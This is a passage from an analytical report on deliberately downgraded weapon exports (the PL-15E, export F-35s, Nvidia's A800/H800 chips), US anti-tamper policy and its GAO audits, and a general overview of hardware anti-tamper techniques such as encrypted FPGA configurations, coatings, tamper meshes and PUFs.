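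This last possibility mattered on the night of 6–7 May 2025, when Indian and Pakistani fighters fought across their border in the first known combat use of any PL-15. Pakistan said it shot down five Indian aircraft, including three French-made Rafales. Most of the claim lacks independent confirmation, but photographs and video support the loss of at least one Rafale.

Reuters interviewed two Indian and three Pakistani officials, according to a summary in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The officials attributed the loss mainly to an Indian misjudgement of the missile's range, and much less to the Rafale's performance (Shah and Patel, 2025, *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear*). Indian crews thought they were safe beyond roughly 150 km, about the export figure. Pakistani officials say the shot came from around 200 km, and the Indian officials thought the distance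 might have been longer, according to The Aviationist (2025). That would put it among the longest air-to-air kills on record.

If the missile did fly 200 km, Pakistan may have received a version closer to China's own than the export label suggested, or China may have advertised a conservative range for the export variant. But the reported distance may be wrong. Officials on both sides had reasons to prefer a longer one, because it gave Pakistan a record and let India explain the loss without blaming its pilots or an expensive French aircraft. Pakistani officials also say they jammed Indian communications, which India disputes, so range may not fully explain the shootdown.

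If India did rely on the published export figure, that figure misled an enemy that had never bought the weapon, much as Suvorov claimed that Soviet export models misled Western intelligence services. The evidence about India comes from five unnamed officials, and China may not have planned the effect.

### The debris in Punjab

Some missiles that Pakistan fired fell in Indian territory without hitting anything. Villagers near Kamahi Devi, in the Hoshiarpur district of Punjab, found one with its rear body largely intact and part of what appeared to be the guidance section nearby. Indian Air Force personnel reached the site on 9 May. An Indian news agency reported that they had deactivated and destroyed the missile, but TWZ thought this unlikely because they could learn so much from it.

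TWZ suggests that a missile might survive like this if it runs out of energy without finding a target, because it then hits the ground fairly slowly. Pilots on both sides reportedly stayed on their own side of the border, so they often fired at long range and turned away before they could guide their missiles all the way. If this is right, the long range that makes the PL-15E valuable also made it more likely that a neighbouring country would recover one.

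The missile was lost about as quickly as the Sidewinder. In 1958 China had an American Sidewinder four days after the first combat, and in 2025 India had a Chinese missile within three days. India had not bought the missile, and no buyer had handed it over. India got it because Pakistan had used it as intended.

Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence institute, said in the Financial Times the same day that the use of the PL-15E was potentially "highly significant" because it would demonstrate a Chinese AESA seeker on a long-range missile in combat (extract in RUSI's *China's J-10 'Dragon' shows teeth in India-Pakistan combat debut*, 2025). The seeker is the most useful part to recover for anyone designing countermeasures, but TWZ points out that even a burnt-out motor can reveal something about performance, and that the body's materials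 can show the quality of the manufacturer's controls.

The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), India's state weapons developer, analysed the missile. The main public account of its findings is a Hindustan Times report of 18 October 2025, which Army Recognition's *India Investigates Recovered Chinese PL-15E Missile* (2025) and The Defense Post repeated. According to this account, DRDO found a compact AESA radar, a propellant that gives speeds above Mach 5, and advanced protection against jamming. The missile had no self-destruct mechanism, an inexpensive precaution that might have limited what DRDO could learn from it. DRDO reportedly decided to build features of the seeker and the two-pulse motor into the Astra Mark 2, an Indian air-to-air missile already in development.

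Each of these claims traces back to unnamed sources in one newspaper. Even the website Defence Security Asia, which covers the subject enthusiastically, cautions that the more detailed accounts are not based on officially released technical evaluations. It also carries a report that Japan gained access to the debris, but that claim needs better support. The Astra programme began before the debris was found, so a future Astra with an AESA seeker would not prove that DRDO took the idea from China. DRDO may have used the debris to confirm choices it had already made, which would still save it time.

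Even with these doubts, the reported findings matter for judging the downgrade, because the known difference between the two missiles is range, while DRDO reportedly learned about the seeker, the propellant and the resistance to jamming. If the PL-15E carries the same seeker as the domestic missile, its shorter range did not protect the part that a rival most wanted. If China fitted a simpler seeker for export, DRDO has learned only about that one and may now underrate the original. No public evidence shows which is true. TWZ notes that the missile would threaten American aircraft in a war with China, so the United States would be interested in anything India was willing to share.

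China also exposed the missile's radar signal by letting a customer use it. An AESA seeker has to transmit to find its target, and an enemy aircraft with the right receivers can record the signal. India and others may have collected such recordings on the night of the battle, whether or not any missile came down intact.

### The F-47 and the Saudi F-35s

In March 2025 President Trump announced that Boeing would build the F-47, a new fighter for the US Air Force, and said that allies might one day be able to buy a weaker version. *Access denied?* (Hunt, 2025) gives his words as "with a 10% degraded capability". According to news reports at the time, he explained that allies might not always be allies. Kirshin describes the same motive behind Soviet sales, though Soviet officials did not state it in front of their customers.

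No export F-47 exists, so nobody can say whether its features would be removed or disabled. A 10 per cent cut in a fighter's capability also has no agreed meaning, and its effect depends on what the seller reduces. An aircraft with 10 per cent less combat radius can reach 19 per cent less territory, since area grows with the square of the radius (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). But the distance at which a given radar detects an aircraft grows only with the fourth root of its radar cross-section, the measure of how strongly it reflects radar. If the export version were 10 per cent more reflective, the radar would detect it from only about 2.4 per cent farther away.

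Hunt, an analyst writing for the defence publisher Shephard, warns against reading too much into an offhand remark. He contrasts it with the F-22, which the United States never offered even in a downgraded version, despite interest from Japan, Israel and Australia. He imagines an export F-47 without some critical systems, which customers could replace with equipment they choose. Ukraine did roughly this with its howitzers, though the Americans had not designed the gun for it.

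The F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia is further advanced, and sources disagree on whether it involves a downgrade at all. American law complicates the sale because it guarantees Israel a "qualitative military edge", meaning better weapons than its neighbours have, and Israel has been the only country in the Middle East with the F-35. When Trump announced in November 2025 that he would sell it to Saudi Arabia, American officials told Reuters that the Saudi aircraft would lack the advanced weapons and electronic warfare equipment of the Israeli ones. According to the same report, Dawn's *US F-35 jets to be sold to Saudi Arabia to lack Israel's advanced features* (2025), every foreign buyer gets a lesser fighter than the American one, and Washington could keep the Saudi jets inferior by controlling which software they get. Douglas Birkey, an outside expert quoted in the report, thought Saudi Arabia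 was unlikely to get the AIM-260, a new American missile with a range of more than 120 miles.

TWZ's *Impact Of Selling F-35s To Saudi Arabia On The Region* (2025) disputes much of this. Every foreign customer except Israel has received the standard F-35A, and Saudi Arabia probably would too. Israel's jets are better because it adds its own electronic warfare equipment and weapons, which no other customer is allowed to do. They can also fly for an extended period without the manufacturer's support, while Saudi jets would soon stop flying without American contractors, parts and data systems. On this account, Israel's additions explain the gap, and Washington need not remove anything from the Saudi jets. Hunt likewise writes that there has never been any sign that export F-35s are downgraded.

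TWZ is more convincing on the hardware because it explains its view. The F-35 programme has worked hard to keep all its aircraft alike, and a special variant for a small order would be slow and expensive. But TWZ assumed an order of about 24 aircraft, and the United States has since approved twice as many, which weakens the argument a little. Reuters and TWZ agree that software can create differences between aircraft with the same hardware.

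TWZ considers two ways of weakening the Saudi jets without redesigning them:

- The United States could deliver the current standard but hold back Block 4, a large package of upgrades that includes a new radar, more missiles and better electronic warfare. The Saudi aircraft would then become an older generation while others moved ahead.
- It could lock some functions in software, such as advanced radar modes or parts of the aircraft's library of known threats. These would be disabled features.

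Software locks would reassure Israel more than they would protect American secrets. As TWZ notes, they do not prevent physical espionage, because a spy with access to the aircraft could still examine its shape, coatings and electronics. American intelligence warns that China might gain such access through Saudi Arabia, as Ynet's *US approves potential $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports. Better physical security would do more to protect those secrets. Kikar HaShabbat's *ישראל דורשת פיצוי* ("Israel demands compensation") describes American recommendations to admit only American and Saudi citizens to the bases and to remove Chinese equipment from critical infrastructure.

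Defense News' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the State Department approved the sale on 17 September 2026. The sale covers 48 aircraft and 49 engines, and the US government says it will not alter the military balance in the region. Kikar HaShabbat expects limits on Saudi software, electronic warfare and weapons, and deliveries from about 2030 to 2032. The United States therefore still has years to decide how much the Saudi jets will lack. Trump has spoken against a weaker version. Sitting beside the Saudi crown prince in November 2025, he said that Israel would like the Saudis to get "planes of reduced caliber" but that he thought both countries should have the "top of the line".

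Offering Saudi Arabia a weaker F-35 was supposed to make the sale acceptable to Israel, but it has only partly done so. A government spokesperson said in November 2025 that Israel expected to keep its access to more advanced American weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel expects to keep regional military edge despite planned sale of F-35s* (2025). The Israeli Air Force still opposed the sale, and the wider defence establishment reportedly did too, according to Israel National News' *Israel concerned Saudi F-35 sale could undermine IDF's military edge* (2026). Israeli officials were preparing to ask for compensation, including bunker-busting bombs and a share in developing new missile defences. The United States may therefore have to give Israel more weapons even if it downgrades the Saudi jets.

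### Nvidia's reduced chips

The clearest recent case of a product weakened to limit the buyer is civilian. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips, which developers need to train an AI model on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia then made the A800, a version of its A100 that exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Nvidia said the chip could not be programmed to exceed that limit. It later made the H800, a similar version of the newer H100. A year after the first rule, the department dropped the test of link speed and counted computing performance alone, which caught both chips, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20 to comply. Washington required a licence for the H20 as well in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant licences. Chinese authorities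 discouraged companies from buying the chip, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200. The A800 had the same architecture as the A100, so the restrictions were not meant to hide a design. Their aim throughout was to limit how much computing Chinese developers could do.

| Export | What the buyer did not get | Kind of downgrade | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrams tanks for Ukraine | Depleted-uranium armour | Removed feature, on an older model | Keep the armour from rivals |
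| M777 howitzers for Ukraine | Satellite navigation and onboard computers | Removed feature | Keep the electronics from capture |
| HIMARS launchers for Ukraine | The ability to fire ATACMS | Probably a disabled feature | Avoid strikes deep inside Russia |
| PL-15E missiles for Pakistan | About 55 km of reported range | Unknown | Not stated |
| F-35As for Saudi Arabia | Israel's additions, perhaps Block 4 and some software functions | Not yet settled | Preserve Israel's lead |
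| A800 and H800 chips for China | Fast links between chips | Weaker hardware performance | Limit the buyer's computing power |

Secrecy was the main aim only for the tanks and the howitzers. With the launchers and the chips, Washington worried about how the buyer would use them, not about copying. Those limits should therefore be judged by whether the buyer got around them rather than by how far a copier lags behind. Ukraine got around the limits on its howitzers by writing its own software, and Chinese developers had a strong incentive to do the same with their chips.

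### What buyers do about it

The attempt by the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to buy F-35s is the best-documented case of a sale that stalled over the seller's protections. In November 2020 the American government notified Congress that the UAE had asked to buy up to 50 F-35As (Congressional Record, 2020). The Emiratis broke off talks in December 2021, which TWZ attributes to their objections to strict safeguards that the Americans wanted in order to keep the technology from China. A defence journalist quoted by TWZ had heard nothing to suggest that price was the problem, while people in both countries pointed to American concern about the UAE's use of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company.

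The UAE ordered 80 French Rafales that same month, though its air force said they would complement the F-35, not replace it. The episode is strong evidence that a buyer will reject a seller's conditions, but weaker evidence that it will reject an inferior aircraft. The Reuters report in Dawn lists "aircraft capabilities" among the disputes that held up the Emirati and Qatari deals, alongside delivery dates and Chinese access, but does not say how much each mattered. Buyers also see American safeguards and downgrades in much the same way, as signs that the seller does not trust them.

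Hunt sees signs of the same resentment among closer allies. Britain, Italy and Japan all fly the F-35 and are now developing a fighter together. At a conference in London in May 2025, speakers from each country stressed that every partner would be free to develop its own version, with full access to the systems and software. F-35 buyers have nothing like that freedom or access, for reasons connected with the plane's source code. Hunt concedes that the overlap may be a coincidence, and the three countries also want work for their own aircraft industries. He adds that France's Dassault won Rafale sales to India partly by letting it replace standard French equipment with Israeli equipment.

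Other F-35 sales have run into trouble for reasons other than weaker exports. Spain cancelled a planned purchase in 2025, Switzerland may buy fewer because of rising costs, and Canada is reviewing its order. *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry* (Abramson and Klare, 2026) connects this uncertainty with pressure on NATO members to build up their own defences and with the question of whether they will buy American weapons at all. It does not mention downgrades. The article also quotes a newspaper editorial in which the American defence and foreign secretaries proposed to sell "good enough systems that are inexpensive" beside the most advanced ones. Buyers who knowingly choose a cheaper weapon have less reason for resentment than buyers who pay full price and later find something missing.

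Customers often accept a downgraded version when the alternatives are worse. Hunt expects most of them to take the path of least resistance, and Saudi Arabia seems to be doing so. It could buy the American F-15EX, the European Typhoon or the Rafale, whose makers have all courted it, but TWZ expects it to prefer the F-35 for military reasons and prestige. Pakistan's experience gives buyers another reason to accept a reduced version. Its pilots had the PL-15E, with the shorter advertised range, and the loss of a Rafale to that missile led people to ask whether Western weapons could still beat Chinese ones. The downgraded missile was good publicity for China, whereas the T-72 was the subject of jokes after 1991.

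## The American anti-tamper requirement and what it costs

The United States downgrades some of the weapons it exports, but it sells others that are close to its own, and its forces lose some in battle. The Pentagon has required anti-tamper protection for such weapons since 1999. Weapons programmes have struggled to follow the requirement, partly because the manager who decides whether a weapon needs protection usually has to pay for it from that weapon's budget.

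### From memorandum to directive

On 4 February 1999 the under secretary of defense in charge of buying weapons directed the military services to use anti-tamper techniques. According to GAO's 2004 audit, guidelines issued in 2000 applied the requirement to all new and upgraded weapons, and the services were to consider it for weapons they exported or developed with allies. Weapons past the design phase were exempt unless a senior official decided otherwise, so the policy at first left out most weapons then in production.

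In 2001 the under secretary made the Air Force the "executive agent", responsible for the policy across the department. The office had two full-time staff during GAO's audit work in 2003 and four by 2008. At the time of the audit, its budget was about $8 million a year, which also had to cover research projects.

For a 2008 follow-up audit, GAO spoke to each service's anti-tamper coordinators. One thought programme managers, who each run the development and purchase of one weapon, might disregard the memoranda because they were so broad. Others said that reviews of a weapon's progress did not always cover anti-tamper. GAO recommended formal direction for the whole department. The Pentagon disagreed because it was already revising a related instruction, but it did not say when it would finish.

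The Department of Defense issued the formal order, Directive 5200.47E, in September 2015, more than seven years after that audit and sixteen years after the first memorandum, which the order cancelled. The department last amended it in December 2020, to move responsibility for the policy to the under secretary for research and engineering. That version was still current in August 2026, according to *DoW Directives*, the official list kept by the department, which is now called the Department of War.

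The directive covers American forces' own weapons and those sent abroad by any route, including foreign military sales, in which the US government is the seller; direct commercial sales, in which a company sells under an export licence; joint development with allies; and transfers of surplus equipment. In each case, the requirement applies when the item itself contains critical program information. Even then, the directive calls for "cost-effective, risk-based protections" and for anti-tamper only "when warranted".

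### What counts as critical

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) runs the government's arms sales and publishes the rules for them. *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, a chapter of its sales manual, gives software algorithms and specific hardware as examples of critical program information, whether they are in the weapon itself or in the training and maintenance equipment.

In *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update*, Woods (2023), the Pentagon's director for anti-tamper, said engineers should identify CPI by breaking a system down as far as possible and looking for attributes that exceed set performance thresholds. Unmodified commercial parts do not count as CPI, nor do a weapon's designs, performance, vulnerabilities or weaknesses.

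North Vietnamese pilots were helped to escape early Sidewinders by knowing the angle beyond which the missile could not follow them. Surprisingly, that angle would not be critical program information under this guidance. The Pentagon would have to keep it secret by other means, such as classifying the document that contained it. Anti-tamper could not stop a spy from reading the angle in the missile's specifications, but it could still stop an enemy with a captured missile from working it out. Woods includes preventing "hands-on" countermeasure development among the aims of anti-tamper.

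The need for anti-tamper protection also depends on where a secret is stored. An engineer who configures a chip for a weapon may have the same secret on a computer, on the device that programs the chip, and on the chip. Woods would consider only the chip for anti-tamper, because only the chip ends up in the weapon. Computer security and vetted staff protect the other two copies.

### From the first design to the customer

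Suppose the Army is developing a missile with a new algorithm for telling aircraft from decoy flares. The programme office should identify the algorithm as critical early in development. If a foreign government later asks to buy the missile, a further review may add items that the office missed or that matter only because of who the buyer is.

The amount of protection depends on what Woods calls the consequence of compromise, meaning how much military advantage the United States would lose and how much time and money it would need to regain it. It also depends on exposure, since a missile that infantry carry into battle is more likely to reach an enemy laboratory than a radar at a base in Nebraska. Intelligence agencies estimate which countries want the technology and which could reverse engineer it.

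The office then chooses techniques, such as encryption or protective coatings, with advice from the National Security Agency. It describes them in a plan that starts as a concept and becomes more detailed as the missile's design does. The Air Force's anti-tamper office approves the final plan before the critical design review, where engineers settle the detailed design. The anti-tamper office also compares plans across the department, in case another service uses the same algorithm without protecting it.

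Evaluators from outside the programme check the finished protection. Woods describes an expert review whose report supports "risk acceptance", meaning that an official may field a weapon knowing that some weakness remains. For American forces, that official weighs cost, schedule and performance. A sale to another country is also a foreign policy decision, made by a different chain of command.

The agency handling an export sale must complete its anti-tamper review before it submits the package for notifying Congress, and if it finds nothing critical it must document that, according to DSCA. It cannot make the buyer a formal offer until the Air Force office has approved the anti-tamper plan in writing. If no plan exists, the programme office must submit one at least 60 days before the planned offer. Testing must finish 60 days before any hardware leaves, and the Air Force office must then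 confirm in writing that the results were satisfactory.

### The right to build it in

Buyers have little say in this. In the sales manual, the US government "reserves the right" to put anti-tamper technology into any weapon on offer that contains critical program information. *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance* (Kohler, 2005), a memorandum by the general then in charge of DSCA, introduced the clause. It also revised a note, required in every formal offer of equipment, which told the buyer that the protection would not affect operations, maintenance or logistics as long as the buyer followed the technical documentation. DSCA's 2012 rewrite of the manual superseded the memorandum, but the manual still contains the reserved right.

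A buyer therefore agrees to devices that it probably cannot examine, since the Pentagon usually classifies the techniques used on a particular weapon. The buyer may also pay to maintain this protection, which is partly meant to keep out its own engineers, because the manual tells American officials to include that cost in the offer.

The condition about technical documentation also shifts some risk to the buyer. If a technician opens a sealed unit that the manual says to return to the United States, and the unit stops working, the seller could reply that the assurance never covered this. This restricts a country that wants to repair its own aircraft in wartime, though less visibly than a missing radar would.

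### What auditors found in 2003

GAO did its first audit between February and August 2003, at the Senate's request. It interviewed officials from 17 programmes that had some experience of the policy or that the auditors had found themselves. Twelve of these reported critical technologies. The auditors studied six in depth through structured interviews, choosing them to cover different kinds of weapon at different stages of development. This sample can show what goes wrong but not how often, and secrecy prevents readers from checking the results against named weapons.

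Programme managers disagreed widely about what was critical. One listed 400 critical technologies in a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another treated a whole system as one critical technology, which the agency divided into about 15. Listing too many technologies spreads the protection money over hundreds of things that do not need it, while treating the whole system as one leaves engineers without knowing which part to protect.

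An intelligence official told the auditors that two services had used the same critical technology, but only one had identified it as critical and protected it. A rival who obtained the unprotected weapon could have learned about the technology in both. The services eventually protected both systems, but the official thought the problem could recur because nobody had access to every programme's assessments. The Pentagon had tried to collect them in 2001, but some programmes did not reply.

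Other managers reported that their weapons had no critical technologies. A committee that oversees stealth technology told two of them to reconsider, and one then had to add protection as a condition of export. Another manager said his weapon needed no protection because its critical technologies were unclassified, although the Pentagon's guidance says critical technologies can be classified or unclassified. His office estimated that American forces had lost 30 of the weapons in military operations, and the Pentagon had reported that others were trying to reverse engineer the technology.

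The policy gave managers a reason to overlook critical technologies. Most programmes received no separate money for anti-tamper, so identifying a critical technology meant an extra cost and a possible delay. The auditors did not accuse anyone of avoiding the cost on purpose, and the manager with 400 technologies clearly was not doing so. But at the time, an office that reported no critical technologies did not need its service's anti-tamper official to agree. By 2008 the rules directed such offices to ask for that agreement.

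### The bill

The costs below come from five programmes in the 2004 audit. Most are estimates by the programme offices.

| Programme | Cost of protection | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade with a new receiver | $31 million, or 10 per cent | The largest buyer might not afford the planned number |
| Programme short of money | $56 million, or 10 per cent | No protection until separate funding arrived |
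| Programme with a contract in place | $12.5 million, plus perhaps $3,372 a unit | Contributed to a six-month delay |
| Programme awaiting export approval | $87 million for two technologies | Perhaps five years to apply the techniques |
| International programme | No estimate yet | 60 days' delay waiting for one |

GAO describes the $31 million as an increase in "total unit cost". This presumably means the cost of all the units together, since each unit would cost over $300 million if $31 million were a 10 per cent increase in the cost of one. It is unclear whether the two 10 per cent figures are typical, because the Pentagon had not collected costs across its programmes.

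The contractor for the third programme first asked for $35 million, but the office rejected some of the proposed techniques and bought protection for a little over a third of that price. The audit does not describe what the office gave up, so it is unclear whether this was a sensible economy or left a serious gap. The two sides were still negotiating the recurring cost of $3,372 per unit, which at that rate would add up to more than the $12.5 million for design and testing after about 3,700 units. For a weapon produced in tens of thousands, such as a missile, the recurring cost matters more than the engineering cost.

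Testing is also expensive, and the fourth programme expected to spend half of its $87 million on it. Officials said international programmes can cost significantly more, partly because the American and foreign versions may need different techniques. This weakens one of the main reasons for exporting, which is to spread the cost of a single design over more buyers.

Starting late on anti-tamper added to programmes' costs and delays. Several of the programmes with large increases had started on it during development or later, when a new coating or chip could force engineers to change parts they had already finished. One programme was waiting for a technique to protect miniature components. Researchers had expected to finish it in 2002, but by the time of the audit the date had slipped to 2006. Meanwhile, American personnel kept the equipment under guard in a locked room abroad.

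The programme with the $87 million estimate planned to protect its weapon only if the government approved it for export. This saves money if there is no sale, and it guards against a careless or hostile customer. But American forces would fight with unprotected copies, and an enemy who captured one would not need the export version. Protecting only exports may therefore do nothing to slow the copying of any weapon that American troops are likely to lose.

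### The same problems in 2008

GAO's second audit covered 14 programme offices. Seven were considering or using anti-tamper, and the auditors interviewed them in detail. The other seven were not on the Pentagon's lists of such programmes, and GAO wanted to know why. All the 2004 recommendations were still open, although the Pentagon had created a website, an online course and a searchable spreadsheet of critical technologies.

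Identifying critical program information was still subjective. One Air Force office had spent two years trying different ways to list it. The Army had set up a research centre to help, but Army officials thought the centre's approach was incomplete. The services also used the term differently. The Army applied it only to state-of-the-art technology, while the Navy applied it to software and called hardware "critical technologies".

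A Navy database was supposed to show what every programme had identified as critical. The Army contributed, but the Air Force did not because some of its commands had not agreed. The Missile Defense Agency used the database to check its own work but would not add to it because the agency's information was too highly classified for the system.

The audit also found problems with threat assessments, which the first audit had hardly discussed. Programmes received contradictory reports, typically about which foreign countries could reverse engineer a technology. Underestimating that ability leaves an exported weapon exposed, while overestimating it makes the programme pay for protection it does not need. A Defense Intelligence Agency group that wrote such assessments could not complete any for about six months in 2006, and one office later waited six to nine months for its report.

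Four of the five offices that had reached the stage of choosing techniques had difficulty deciding how much protection was enough. The Missile Defense Agency had built a model to help, but the services and the Air Force's anti-tamper office found it too long and complex. One office thought following the general computer security rules would be sufficient.

GAO did not evaluate whether any programme had enough protection. The situation had only partly improved by 2021, when GAO director Bill Russell discussed an audit, released that January, of how the Pentagon protects critical technologies in general (*Protecting Critical Technologies Used in Military Weapons From Adversarial Threats*). Russell credited the Pentagon with a new process for identifying these technologies, but it had not formally given the resulting list to everyone who needed it, including the departments that control exports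 and foreign takeovers. It planned to measure how effective its protections were but had not chosen the measures or decided which office would take charge.

More than twenty years after the first memorandum, the Pentagon still lacked an agreed way to judge its protections as a whole. Individual devices are tested, and classified studies may contain more information. GAO's findings don't show how many years anti-tamper adds to the time a rival needs to make a copy, which is the *c* in the copier's lag.

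Definitions were still inconsistent in 2023, when Woods reported that more than 100 Pentagon documents used the term "critical program information", some with the 2008 or 2015 definition and some with their own. He proposed a single definition for all of them, almost word for word the one now in DSCA's manual. He also noted that nobody was responsible for removing the label once a technology stopped being special, so lists could only grow.

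### Exportability since 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14268, *Reforming Foreign Defense Sales to Improve Speed and Accountability*, on 9 April 2025. It defined "exportability" as building protection in early, and gave the secretaries of state and defense 90 days to send the president a plan for making this a requirement. GAO had already urged the Pentagon in 2004 to settle the cost and techniques of protection early, and by 2023 the requirements for a new weapon could include exportability as an option.

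Adding anti-tamper protection early means spending money on weapons that may never be sold abroad. Suppose, using invented figures, that protection costs $40 million at the design stage and $80 million if engineers have to add it later. If only exports need it, building it in early is cheaper on average when the chance of a sale is above one half. Starting early also avoids delaying the sale, and protection in the basic design covers the American forces' own weapons. Pentagon officials have asserted that early work is cheaper but have not published figures showing by how much.

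The same order aims to cut rules, combine approvals and sell faster. Selling faster conflicts with anti-tamper protection only if the protection is not ready before a customer asks, because the quickest way to meet a deadline is then to accept a weaker plan.

The Pentagon followed with a memorandum on 7 November 2025 that called for building exportability into a system's design from the earliest stages, according to JD Supra's *Department of War Launches Sweeping Realignment of Acquisition and Foreign Military Sales*. The memorandum also moved DSCA and the Defense Technology Security Administration from the under secretary for policy to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who is responsible for buying weapons. The second agency reviews whether a sale would expose sensitive technology. The Department of War (2026) announced that the move was complete on 10 February.

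Supporters of the consolidation expect fewer last-minute delays. Airforce Technology's *Pentagon consolidate DSCA and DTSA to speed up arms sales, boost industry* explains that DSCA could spend years negotiating a sale before the technology reviewers held it up at the end. The article also warns of less outside scrutiny, and notes that GAO found in December 2025 that the department did not routinely check how buyers used and guarded American weapons. That concern is reasonable, since the reviewers now answer to an official whose job includes increasing production and sales. Anti-tamper is partly insulated from this pressure because the directive was still under the department's research and engineering office in August 2026, and the Air Force still approves the plans.

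A second executive order, issued on 6 February 2026, told the government to draw up a catalogue of weapons that it would encourage partners to buy. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, thinks this could lead to a presumption that anything in the catalogue is exportable. In that case officials would have to decide on a weapon's protection before it entered the catalogue, because afterwards they would be under pressure to approve each sale.

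The State Department has meanwhile been loosening its export regulations. ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews* describes a 90-day effort, which ended on 28 October 2026, to speed up licences and limit the US Munitions List to items that give a decisive edge. The list covers items under military export control, and a rule proposed on 1 October would remove most radar altimeters from it, for example. The rule was still a proposal on 18 October, according to Legal 500's *ITAR Reform In 2026* (2026), with comments due by 30 November.

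National Law Review's *Proposed Rule on Broad Revisions to ITAR and its U.S. Munitions List* (2026) describes a provision that would take an item off the munitions list if somebody had "permanently modified" it to remove every military characteristic that put it there. A software lock that the owner could later undo would presumably not qualify, because it disables a feature without removing it. The anti-tamper directive depends on critical program information, not on the munitions list, so a weapon that contains such information would still need an anti-tamper review before export, even if some of its parts had left the list.

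## Anti-tamper techniques and how they have been defeated

Anti-tamper techniques are kept secret, so outsiders cannot look up how long any of them has resisted attack on a particular weapon. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) notes that companies, rather than universities, do most of the design and testing. But weapons also contain types of chips that anyone can buy, and university researchers have published many attacks on those. These attacks are the best public evidence of what a rival's laboratory could do with a captured weapon. They may overstate it, because the researchers worked on laboratory boards, and a weapon designer can add further layers of protection around the same chip.

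### A protected unit from power-on to erasure

Most of this research concerns the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a designer can rearrange after manufacture by loading a new configuration file. Designers use FPGAs widely in aerospace and defence, including in the XM25, an American gun that fired airburst rounds. The configuration file is the main thing worth stealing because it contains the whole design. In a missile, that might include the method for telling an aircraft from a decoy flare.

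Suppose a missile's guidance unit contains an FPGA. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so a separate memory chip stores it and the FPGA loads it each time the unit starts. Anyone who opens the unit can copy the configuration from the memory chip or record it as the FPGA loads it. The designer therefore encrypts the configuration and puts the key inside the FPGA. At power-on, the FPGA decrypts the configuration internally, checks that nobody has altered it and configures itself. It also blocks the commands that engineers normally use to read a configuration.

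Chip makers have disagreed about where to store the key. In 2011 Altera, one of the two largest, burned it into tiny fuses beneath layers of metal. The other, Xilinx (now part of AMD), considered fuses easy to reverse engineer and promoted a memory powered by a small lithium battery. Removing the chip from the board cuts the power and erases the key. A flat battery also erases it, and the owner must then send the device back to its maker for a new key.

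While the unit runs, sensors monitor the supply voltage, the temperature and the clock, which is the regular pulse that keeps the chip's circuits in step. Other sensors can detect opening or drilling of the case. If a reading leaves the permitted range, the unit erases the key and other sensitive data or overwrites them with random values. *NonSense* (Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) treats detection and erasure as separate stages, because detecting tampering protects nothing if the erasure comes too late. The most effective recent attacks stop the erasure.

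Designers must also decide how drastic the response to tampering should be. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for controlling AI chips, describes embedding thousands or millions of one-time switches that would permanently disable a chip. This suits a chip in a warehouse better than one in a missile, where a false alarm during flight would disable the weapon.

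These techniques protect only the information inside the electronics. A rival with the missile can measure its shape, analyse its metal and propellant, and test how strongly its body reflects radar. As with the PL-15E, a receiver can record a radar seeker's signal however well the designer has hidden the program that controls it. If the seeker still works, a rival can also point it at decoys and see which ones it follows. Encryption also can't protect a stealth aircraft's shape and surface materials, which provide much of its stealth and are among its most valuable secrets.

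### Coatings

Unlike a sensor, an opaque coating needs no battery and cannot give a false alarm, but it does not respond to an attack. A rival with several samples can ruin some while learning how to strip the coating from the rest. *Anti-Tamper Radio* also mentions researchers who bypassed a chip's tamper detection by reaching its circuits from the back.

Two of the programmes in GAO's 2004 audit had trouble with coatings. In one, the team applying the coating did not coordinate with the teams working on the rest of the system, and nobody discovered until just before production that the coating made the system malfunction. The programme needed a temporary waiver to test the system without its protection. The other programme could not copy the techniques of a similar weapon, so it tried a general-purpose coating, which also caused malfunctions. It asked a national laboratory for help, but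 the laboratory's solution melted key components. The contractor finally developed a new coating and other protections that worked.

GAO does not explain the malfunctions. A coating can trap heat or change the electrical behaviour of closely packed circuits, and either might be the cause. A coating that works on one weapon may damage another, so a central laboratory cannot simply develop one coating and distribute it.

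Officials of the programme that kept its equipment in a locked room abroad were also not certain that the missing technique would suit that equipment, because researchers were developing the technique for general use. Pentagon officials told GAO that guards and locks can be less reliable than anti-tamper protection. Guards and locks also work only where American personnel can stay with the equipment, so they cannot protect a missile that a buyer takes away and fires.

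### Enclosures and keys made from flaws

A tamper-sensing enclosure surrounds the unit with a mesh of fine conductors. Breaking the mesh with a drill or blade changes its electrical resistance or capacitance, which causes the unit to erase its key. IBM's 4758, a secure computer module, had such a mesh. The enclosure prevents an attacker from connecting instruments to the chips, which most of the published attacks require. But it must let power and data through, so an attacker can still reach the connectors, and the mesh stops working once its battery runs out.

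*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes enclosures that respond to tampering from those that only reveal it to an inspector. A seal that shows tampering can be useful on an exported weapon if the buyer lets the seller inspect it, but not on a captured weapon, because the original owner can't inspect it.

Designers can avoid the battery by deriving the key from the hardware itself. Manufacturing leaves small random differences between individual chips and covers that even the factory cannot reproduce. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that measures these differences and turns them into a key. The unit derives the key again at each start, so no key is stored while the power is off. If the PUF measures the capacitance of a protective cover, drilling through the cover changes the measurements and destroys the key, even without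 a battery or alarm.

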